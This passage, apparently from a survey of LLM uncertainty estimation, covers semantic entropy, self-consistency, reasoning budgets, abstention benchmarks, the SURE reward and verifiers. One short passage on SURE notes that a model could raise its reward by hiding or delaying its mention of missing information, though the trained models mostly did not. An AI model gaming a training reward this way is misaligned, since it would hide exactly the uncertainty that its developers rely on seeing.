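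Later researchers have tried to reduce the compute that semantic entropy needs or to make it more accurate. Some train probes to estimate it from the model's internal state in a single run. Kernel language entropy measures how similar the answers are in meaning instead of sorting them into strict groups. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrects a bias in the version that counts answers, which underestimates entropy when there are few samples. A model with ten equally likely answers has an entropy of 2.30, but an estimate from five samples can't exceed 1.61. The correction accounts for meanings that haven't appeared in the samples.

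Studies disagree on whether semantic entropy is better than a score from a single answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared detection methods on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using five samples where a method needed them. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66, while perplexity, which uses only the token probabilities of one answer, had 0.67 to 0.76. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) found the opposite, also with five samples. Semantic entropy did better than the token probability of one answer in all 12 combinations of model and question set, with averages of 0.76 and 0.64. The number of samples therefore can't explain the disagreement, although differences in models, prompts or grading might. Developers should test the single-answer score on their own questions before generating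 more samples.

### How precise is an agreement rate?

If a model gives its most common answer with probability p, the agreement rate measured from K samples has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/K), so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The table shows the standard error for p = 0.7 and how often a system that requires 80% agreement would answer such a question, even though the true rate is below that threshold.

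| Samples | Standard error | Chance of reaching 80% agreement | Cost at 1.4 cents a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 53% | 7 cents |
| 10 | 0.14 | 38% | 14 cents |
| 20 | 0.10 | 24% | 28 cents |
| 40 | 0.07 | 11% | 56 cents |

Even unanimous answers leave a lot of doubt about the true agreement rate. Five identical answers show with 95% confidence only that the rate is above 55%, by the same reasoning that gave 299 error-free answers in the previous section. Ten identical answers raise that bound to 74%.

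Ranking questions takes less precision than measuring each rate. If the true rates for two questions are 95% and 40%, five samples each will nearly always be enough to rank them correctly. More samples mainly help to separate questions with similar rates, so the AUROC can level off long before the individual estimates become precise.

The formula assumes the samples are independent. A system could save compute by reading off a provisional answer at several points in one reasoning trace, but those answers aren't independent. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that they share most of their reasoning, so an error in it tends to make them wrong together.

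### Stopping early

A system can save samples by drawing a few first and continuing only if they disagree. Suppose it draws three and stops if they all match, but otherwise continues to ten. It then uses 4.0 samples on average when the model gives one answer 95% of the time, and about 9 when the model gives its most common answer only 50% of the time. But in the second case, the first three samples still match about one time in eight, and the system then records full agreement on a question where the model gives other answers half the time.

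Another rule saves less but never changes the decision. If the system answers only when at least eight of ten samples agree, it can stop once eight agree, or once three differ from the leading answer, because no answer can then reach eight. Either rule can add delay, since the system has to check some answers before requesting more.

Ciosek and colleagues use a more flexible rule. Their method estimates the semantic entropy and how uncertain that estimate is. The initial estimate is based on how many different meanings a question usually produces, learned from 200 training questions. Each new sample updates the estimate, and sampling stops when the uncertainty is low enough, so harder questions get more samples.

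The method also uses token probabilities. If the model gives the exact text "1932" a probability of 0.6, then the group of answers that mean 1932 must have a probability of at least 0.6, even if only one sample has produced that text. This makes the estimate useful after a single sample, but the method needs a model whose provider reveals these probabilities.

Ciosek and colleagues tested their method on three models, with 3, 7 and 24 billion parameters, and four question sets. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC. At that rate, about six samples would replace ten, and the sampling cost in the running example would fall from 14 cents to about 8.

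The Bayesian estimate improves most on simple counting when there are few samples. With exactly two samples per question, the average AUROC over the 12 combinations was 0.75 for the Bayesian estimate and 0.68 for simple counting. With five, the figures were 0.78 and 0.76. The Bayesian estimate with two samples therefore did nearly as well as simple counting with five.

### Agreement and stated confidence together

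Sampling is much more expensive with reasoning models because every sample includes a new trace. At 80 cents for a 20,000-token trace, two samples cost $1.60 and eight cost $6.40. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured what such samples add to a confidence score.

The researchers tested three open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1. The 17 tasks were three in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects, and six in a humanities group that included law and business. Each model generated ten samples per question, with an answer and a stated confidence from 1 to 100 in every sample. The researchers then repeatedly picked random subsets of the ten to estimate the AUROC with fewer samples.

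The three scores compared were stated confidence, averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer; self-consistency; and a combined score, the average of the two. If two samples both say 1932, with stated confidence of 90% and 80%, the average stated confidence is 0.85, self-consistency is 1 and the combined score is 0.925.

| Field | Score | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
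|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics | Self-consistency | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Science | Self-consistency | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Science | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
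| Humanities | Self-consistency | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three fields, the combined score with two samples has a higher average AUROC than either score alone with eight samples. The same is true of 14 of the 17 individual tasks, all except the AIME mathematics competition, the GPQA Diamond science questions and law.

One likely reason is that two samples can only agree or disagree, so self-consistency gives every question one of two scores and leaves many ties. Stated confidence breaks those ties. Del and colleagues also found that the two scores are least correlated when there are few samples, so each adds more information to the other. The weighting of the two scores hardly matters, as long as both are included.

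Outside mathematics, adding a second sample and using the combined score raises the AUROC by 0.064 over one stated confidence. Six more samples add only about 0.02 and use four times the compute. By the AUGRC formula given earlier, the rise from 0.738 to 0.802 in science is worth about as much as three more points of accuracy for a model with 70% accuracy. This is a useful gain for twice the compute, but quadrupling the compute after that would be hard to justify unless errors are very harmful.

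The second sample raised AUROC by an average of 0.129 in mathematics, twice the gain in other fields, but most of the difference comes from AIME. That task has only 60 problems, and its AUROC rose by 0.231 from an unusually low 0.664. The other two mathematics tasks gained 0.079 on average, not far above the gain in other fields. Further samples helped more consistently, and going from two to eight added 0.03 to 0.05 on each of the three mathematics tasks, about twice the average elsewhere. Del and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train reasoning models most heavily on mathematics, but they did not test the explanation.

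Adding more signals doesn't always help. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, combined agreement among eight samples with five other signals, including token probability and answer length. On question sets the combination had not been fitted to, its AUROC was no better than that of agreement alone. This doesn't contradict Del and colleagues, because the five signals did not include a confidence figure stated with the answer, and eight samples leave fewer ties to break than two. But it suggests that Del and colleagues' gain may depend on using stated confidence and few samples.

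### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, which is only indirect evidence of whether they are true. If all ten samples give the wrong year for a bridge's opening, say 1930, self-consistency is still 1 and semantic entropy is still zero. A hundred more samples would only increase the system's confidence in that answer.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. They say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

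These consistent errors limit the AUROC of an agreement score. An error repeated in every sample gets the highest possible score, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If a share s of a model's errors are the same in every sample, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2. With 40% of errors consistent, the limit is 0.80, however many samples the system draws.

Consistent errors also limit how low the risk can go. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, always with full agreement among its samples, and gives the same wrong answer in every sample on 8 of the other 20. Even a system that requires unanimous samples would give 88 answers, 8 of them wrong, for a risk of 9%. It could not meet a 5% limit by answering only some of the unanimous questions, because all 88 have the same agreement score.

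Consistent errors appear to be common in small models. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers to each of several hundred factual questions. When all three were wrong, at least two matched in 59% to 77% of cases for Qwen2.5 7B and 62% to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B. One model, for example, answered three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball. Two matching answers out of three is a weak test of consistency, so these figures overstate how many errors would remain consistent across ten samples.

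In a stricter test, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as consistent only if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's main answer. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

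In the four models the researchers examined further, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. The low figures follow almost automatically from the definition, because the researchers selected errors that don't vary. Other scores, including token probability, also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. Different models also tend to make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, so a second model may catch errors that more samples from the first would miss.

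The evidence is mixed for stronger models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled several 2025 models five times on each of 1,037 questions from a law school admission test. The leading models gave five identical answers to 89% to 95% of the questions. A majority vote corrected 18 of the 28 questions that GPT-5 first got wrong, and 9 of 30 for DeepSeek-R1. Some errors therefore did vary between samples, although the paper concludes that the models' errors are deterministic and resist correction by sampling. Most of the benefit came from choosing a better answer. The errors that remained after the vote were typically unanimous, so abstaining when the samples disagreed would have removed few of them.

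Agreement can be much less reliable on hard questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Althoubi notes that students on a graduate course submitted the runs without logging the exact model version, so the 48% is only approximate. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement, using the same data, with 50 samples per question, and new 32-sample runs from open models. With this many samples, the agreement rate has little random noise, so the low values must have another cause.

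More samples can make the chosen answer worse. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a majority vote over 64 samples will almost always choose the wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studied this effect in small models on hard science questions and found that agreement among a few samples could not be used to identify the questions on which voting would do harm.

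Training can make the problem worse by reducing the variation between samples. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give answers with much the same meaning even when they are uncertain. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. It also reduced errors, lowering the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14% on average. Overall, reasoning made agreement a slightly worse confidence score. With eight samples, its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.94 with reasoning and 0.87 to 0.96 without.

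Multiple-choice tests also limit how well a confidence score can perform, because a lucky guess looks the same as a wrong one. Althoubi estimates that 53% of one small model's correct answers on GPQA Diamond were lucky. A score that perfectly separated the other 47% from the errors, but gave the lucky answers the same score as the errors, would have an AUROC of about 0.735. The model's agreement score reached 0.605, which is weak, but less so when compared with 0.735 than with 1.

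### Samples, calls and gains

The table compares the main methods. The gains in the first five rows are relative to a single stated confidence, and the ranges cover the three fields that Del and colleagues tested. The gains for Ciosek and colleagues are relative to the token probability of a single answer and are averaged over their 12 combinations. Because the studies used different models and questions, only figures from the same study are directly comparable. The number of calls for semantic entropy includes the run that produces the assessed answer and up to two calls per comparison.

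| Method | Study | Samples | Calls | AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Del and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0.69–0.74 | – |
| Stated confidence, averaged | Del and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.04–0.10 |
| Self-consistency | Del and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Combined score | Del and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.06–0.13 |
| Combined score | Del and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 0.77–0.88 | 0.08–0.17 |
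| Semantic entropy, by counting | Ciosek and colleagues | 5 | 14–26 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Semantic entropy, Bayesian | Ciosek and colleagues | 2 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Semantic entropy, Bayesian | Ciosek and colleagues | 5 | 14–26 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | 10 | 29–101 | 0.79 | 0.10 over entropy of the exact wording |

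## Does longer reasoning help a model know when not to answer?

Repeated sampling spreads computation over several attempts at a question. A system can also use it on one longer reasoning trace, and most current models have an effort setting or a token budget to control this. At $40 per million output tokens, lengthening a trace from 500 to 8,000 tokens raises its price from 2 cents to 32. Longer traces often produce more right answers on hard problems. Selective answering also requires that the confidence score separate right answers from wrong ones better, or that the model abstain more often when it would be wrong.

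### Problems the model can solve

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) found that longer reasoning helps with competition mathematics. They ran two open models with 32 billion parameters, s1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. To control the length of the reasoning, they added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early, and forced an answer once it reached its budget, which ranged from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. The confidence score was the probability of the answer's tokens, which is easy to compare across problems because every AIME answer has three digits. The system answered only if the score passed a threshold, set at 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

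At a threshold of 0, the models answered every problem, and accuracy rose with the budget. At the stricter thresholds, they answered few problems on small budgets and more on large ones, because R1's average confidence in its correct answers kept rising, even as that average came to include new correct answers. Confidence probably rises because a model on a short budget has to answer partway through its working, when several numbers still look possible. After a longer trace, it often only has to copy out a result it has already reached.

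Accuracy among the answered problems sometimes fell as the budget grew, which need not mean that the model got worse. Suppose that at the 0.95 threshold a model answers 5 of the 30 problems with a small budget, all correctly, and 20 with a large one, 17 of them correctly. Jurayj and colleagues score such results with a penalty of 0, 1 or 20 points for each wrong answer:

| Budget | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 20 |
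|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 0 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Large | 17 | 3 | 85% | 17 | 14 | −43 |

The large budget is better here unless a wrong answer loses more than 4 points. In the experiment, with a penalty of 1, both models scored far higher at the 0.95 threshold than when they answered everything. The two models improved at about the same rate when wrong answers carried no penalty, but with the penalty and the 0.95 threshold, R1 did much better than the other model at large budgets.

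Thirty problems are enough to show a large trend, especially since Jurayj and colleagues used the same problems at every budget, but too few to measure a small risk. Each problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, and an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 9 points. By the same reasoning that required 299 error-free answers to show a risk below 1%, 30 right answers out of 30 would show only that the risk is below about 10%. With a 20-point penalty for a wrong answer, the risk on each answer must be below 5% for answering to be worthwhile.

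More reasoning can also make a model abandon a right answer, which researchers call overthinking. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models with up to 16,000 tokens and added the 2025 AIME. R1's accuracy was 54% at 8,000 tokens, 56% at 12,000 and 55% at 16,000. In one case, R1 had found the right answer, 220, by 4,000 tokens, then reconsidered some boundary cases and changed it to 198. The example is convincing, but the paper's count of such changes can't be right. It lists 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, which would have lowered accuracy, but the reported accuracy rose by a point. On another set of mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest, or 4 to 30 cents at the price above.

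### Facts the model may not have

The results are less favourable on factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on SimpleQA and two other question sets, without web search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Their main measure of error is generalized risk, the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly.

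Accuracy rarely improved much with more reasoning. o4-mini's reasoning trace grew more than eightfold with almost no change in accuracy. Wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort.

Longer reasoning reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA in two models, by 4 points in Grok-3 mini and by 12 in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. About nine in ten of the avoided errors became abstentions rather than right answers. In all of these models, then, the effort setting worked largely like a change in the threshold for answering, raising it in some and lowering it in others. Majority voting over 15 samples was more consistent, reducing wrong answers in all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested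 this way.

One trace from gpt-oss-20b shows how a model can grow more confident in a doubtful guess as it reasons. Asked when someone received an honour, the model gave up at low effort. At high effort it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong, and invented supporting details. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They report that the model's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort. Because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, the wrong answer came after more tokens than at low effort, but most of the extra reasoning followed it.

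There is also a mathematical limit. Suppose the answer is one of m equally likely possibilities and nothing else helps to infer it, as with a stranger's birthday. Reasoning without outside sources only processes what the trained model already contains, so it can't add information about the answer. If the model contains an amount of information I about it, measured in natural logarithms, the probability of not giving the right answer is at least

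1 − (I + ln 2) / ln m

For a birthday that never appeared in the training data, I is zero and m is 365, so the formula implies that the model fails at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. This bound is loose, and the true figure is 99.7%. The theorem limits only how often the model can answer correctly. A model that lacks the fact can still abstain, so the theorem doesn't explain why wrong answers increase.

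These comparisons all start from a model that already reasons a little. Zhao and colleagues also compared a short trace with none or almost none. From their shares of right and wrong answers on SimpleQA, we can calculate coverage and risk:

| Model | Tokens in the short trace | Coverage, without and with | Risk, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 45% → 56% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 296 | 97% → 63% | 85% → 65% |
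| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 42% → 71% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 61% → 72% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 81% → 33% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 469 | 53% → 37% | 92% → 91% |

GPT-5 gained the most from longer reasoning. It answered more questions and halved its risk with a trace that would cost 2 cents at $40 per million tokens. The first few hundred tokens helped far more than the next few thousand. The other models mostly changed how often they answered, apart from GPT-5 mini, which also became more reliable.

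### Confidence that grows with the trace

Longer reasoning can also change the confidence a model states. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with each model giving an answer and a confidence figure. On the GPQA science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and the calibration error rose much more.

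Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error is the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude as effort increased. This matters to a user who reads the stated confidence. A developer can correct for it by recalibrating, unless the ranking of answers by confidence also gets worse, which they did not measure.

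*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple model of how this could happen. The language model commits to a guess, and each later sentence tends to support it. The trace looks more consistent and stated confidence rises, but the chance of being right doesn't change. This explanation assumes that the language model never changes its guess, so it may fit a search for a forgotten date, but it can't fit the AIME results, where longer traces led to many new right answers.

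Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Every model's ranges missed it far more than 5% of the time. With more reasoning effort, the ranges became narrower, but how often they contained the true value did not change significantly.

### Questions with something missing

Some questions can't be answered as they stand. If a vet prescribes a drug for a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* draws on 20 datasets of questions that leave out necessary information, rest on false premises or outdated facts, or concern matters of opinion. Its main measure is recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should.

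The benchmark compared two 2025 reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Training to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects this training targets most. A separate test varied the length of the reasoning trace in one of the reasoning models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With longer traces, accuracy on answerable problems rose, but abstention recall did not improve on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

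Training and trace length therefore have separate effects, and the evidence that training does harm is stronger. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that don't exist, also found that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, but a bigger reasoning budget did not make this worse. gpt-oss-20b even hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, although many of its longer traces ran past the token limit.

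The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* often expressed uncertainty in the trace and then gave a definite answer. Such remarks are not a dependable warning that an answer is wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that training to reason makes models acknowledge uncertainty more often. In many cases, these acknowledgements were unrelated to whether the answer was right. In others, they tended to accompany wrong answers, as a useful warning would.

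Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for signs that models detect a flawed problem before they answer it. They gave five open models mathematics problems with missing or impossible conditions, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. When the models failed to abstain, they either invented the missing information or repeated their reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. The researchers then interrupted the failed traces at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases with repeated reasoning, interrupting the model could produce a correct abstention.

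With so many interruptions, a few of those abstentions may have been luck. Most of the models could also explain what was wrong with the problem, but the researchers had already told them it was unanswerable. Better evidence comes from a simple classifier that used the models' internal activations to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the trace, its accuracy was usually above 80%.

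Stopping the reasoning sooner made the models abstain more often on the flawed problems. One existing method, which ends the trace when its provisional answers agree, raised Qwen3-8B's abstention on these problems from 47% to 66% and cut its average trace from 4,411 tokens to 1,710, with little change in accuracy on answerable problems. A smaller model's abstention rose more, from 21% to 56%, but its accuracy on answerable problems fell by 7 points. Liu and colleagues instead used the classifier to decide when to intervene, which raised the smaller model's abstention to 74% and lowered its accuracy by only 2 points.

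### How people compare

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, gave people the same kinds of questions. They recruited 126 participants and kept the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw six questions from a pool of 24, half of them unanswerable. For each question, the participant first chose "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or what was missing. Some questions were worth more points than others, to test whether higher stakes made participants more careful.

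People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less reliably than answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both kinds, and took longer when a question was worth more. Seven open reasoning models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all abstained less well than the participants. Their reasoning traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The comparison is fairly even in that both the participants and the models were warned that information might be missing, but the sample of questions was small and the human times include typing.

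Tsvilodub and colleagues then had another language model mark every sentence in a trace that mentioned missing information. The first such sentence came within about the first quarter of the trace, and they conclude that the rest may be redundant. For the four models they later trained, the average trace on an unanswerable question was 1,261 tokens, so a quarter is about 315. This probably understates how many tokens a model needs, because the first mention can be tentative, and the model may have to reread the question to confirm that the information is missing.

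### A reward for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues used this finding to design a training reward, which they call SURE. The training works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. Each response gets a reward of 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5e. Here a is 1 if the model answered correctly or was right to abstain, and 0 otherwise. The redundancy e is (n − k)/n, where n is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. If there is no such sentence, e is zero.
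3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. The training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The researchers compared it with a plain length penalty, which gives 1 point for a right response and deducts 0.0001 for each token over a limit, set at 200 for the smaller models. The table applies both rewards to invented examples, at 30 tokens per sentence:

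| Response | Sentences | First mention of missing information | SURE reward | Length-penalty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains correctly, soon after noticing | 12 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Abstains correctly, after much more reasoning | 40 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Notices the gap, then invents a figure | 40 | 10 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| Invents a figure without noticing the gap | 40 | None | 0.50 | −0.10 |
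| Solves an answerable problem correctly | 40 | None | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The last row shows the advantage of SURE. A length penalty penalizes all working beyond the limit, even when the problem needs it, while SURE penalizes only what follows the first mention of missing information. The two rows above the last show a weakness of SURE. A model that never mentions the gap earns more than one that mentions it and answers anyway, so a model could raise its reward by not mentioning missing information, or by mentioning it later. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked whether the trained models delayed the mention and found that they mostly shortened their traces instead.

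They trained three models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion on a mixture with 60% unanswerable questions. The abstract reports an average gain in abstention of 14.7% and a 44% reduction in trace length, while the results section gives the gain in recall as 0.175. The table compares the rewards, and its two recall columns cover only the three smaller models.

| Training reward | Trace tokens, unanswerable | Trace tokens, answerable | Change in answer accuracy | Recall, opinion or false premise | Recall, other unanswerable |
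|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 1,055 | – | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −0.09 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −0.03 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

On these AbstentionBench questions, SURE gave the smallest gain in recall. The accuracy-only reward raised recall more but left the traces almost as long as before. It also scored slightly higher on grade-school mathematics, with an average recall of 0.71 and accuracy of 0.76 over the four models, against 0.69 and 0.73 for SURE. So most of the improvement in abstention probably came simply from rewarding correct abstentions, which other training methods also do. SURE's own contribution is to halve the length of the trace on unanswerable questions with little loss of accuracy.

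SURE also lets models reason longer when a task is important. When the prompt said that a task was very important, the smaller SURE models added 354 tokens to their reasoning traces on unanswerable questions, compared with 103 for the models trained with a length penalty.

### Effort settings on frontier models

Most of the models above are small or date from 2025. For newer ones, the published results show only slight effects. On the current knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For Claude Fable 5.2:

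| Effort | Right | Net score | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 14% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 14% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 13% |

The figures are rounded, so a one-point change means little. In an earlier edition of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra scored a net 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. Neither comparison includes low effort, where Zhao and colleagues found the largest gains.

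*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models with and without reasoning, checking their statements against an artificial world whose true state is known. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% without reasoning, 5.0% at low and medium effort, and 4.8% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where its rate went from 20% to 27%.

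Programming agents face a similar choice when a bug report is out of date and they should change nothing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. As effort rose from low to extra high, GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in 61.5%, 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% of cases, but the trend is not statistically significant. The same model scored 60.5% at extra-high effort in the study's main experiment, so repeating a test can make a bigger difference than raising effort from low to extra high.

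### Does missing information explain the conflict?

Extra reasoning might help when the model can work out the answer, but not when a fact or premise is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested this most directly by giving GPT-5 mini 200 questions that each require several hard-to-find pieces of evidence. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the wrong-answer rate by more than 10 percentage points. The model and questions were the same, so access to the facts made the difference. The AIME results and the improved calibration on GPQA also fit this explanation.

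Other results on facts only partly fit it. GPT-5's large gain from a short trace on SimpleQA suggests that a model may need some reasoning to retrieve a fact it has learned. Grok-3 mini abstained more after longer reasoning, so a longer trace can sometimes help a model recognise that it doesn't know a fact. GPT-5.4 mini could have run the code to check whether each bug was still there, but more effort made little difference.

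The explanation is weakest for missing premises. A careful reader can tell that a problem lacks a necessary figure, and Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that models often can too, but answer anyway. A more likely cause is that training mostly rewards giving answers. This would explain why Tsvilodub and colleagues' accuracy-only reward improved abstention without shortening the traces. The training explanation also fits the way GPT-5.4 mini responded to instructions. When Gloaguen and colleagues told it to reproduce the bug first and to change nothing if the bug was gone, correct abstentions rose from 60.5% to 88.5%. Telling it only to reproduce the bug lowered them to 47.5%.

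The fuller instruction made the model more likely to abstain but did not teach it to tell a complete fix from a partial one. On bugs that an earlier patch had fixed only partly or wrongly, where the model should have changed the code, the share of cases in which it made no change rose from 77% to 94%.

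## What does a separate verifier add, and what does it cost?

A verifier accepts or rejects a proposed answer. To do this, it must distinguish a complete fix from a partial one, which GPT-5.4 mini failed to do. After a rejection, the system can abstain, which lowers the risk, or generate another answer, which can raise it.

### Kinds of verifier

- A scoring model reads the question and the answer once and outputs a number. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to score mathematical solutions from a model with 32 billion. Scoring 32 solutions took 2% as much compute as writing them.
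- A critic writes out its examination of the answer before giving a verdict. In the same tests, one critique of each solution took over 50% more compute than the solutions did. In proportion, a 1.4-cent answer would need about 2.2 cents for a critique, but only 0.03 cents for a score.
- In a self-check, the model that gave the answer also judges it. This can take a single extra output token, "True" or "False", or as many tokens as a full critique.
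- An outside check runs the code, checks a proof or searches for sources. Running a short program costs almost nothing, while a web search costs at least a cent.

These verifiers also differ in the information they can use. A self-check has only the knowledge that produced the answer, while a different model may have learned other facts or make different mistakes. Only an outside check can add evidence that no model contains. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that earlier research found prompted self-correction unreliable without outside feedback.

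### From acceptance rates to risk

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The verifier lets through 63 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Coverage is 69%, and risk falls from 30% to 6/69, or 8.7%. It also withholds 7 right answers.

The same result comes from multiplying the odds that an answer is right before the check by the ratio of the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Here, the odds that an accepted answer is right are 70/30 × 90/20, or 10.5 to 1. A 1% risk requires odds of 99 to 1, so a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers could accept only about 2% of wrong ones.

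How often an accepted answer is right depends on the question as well as the verifier. On a question that the model gets right only 10% of the time, the same verifier accepts a right answer in 9% of attempts and a wrong one in 18%, so two thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong.

### Retrying until an answer passes

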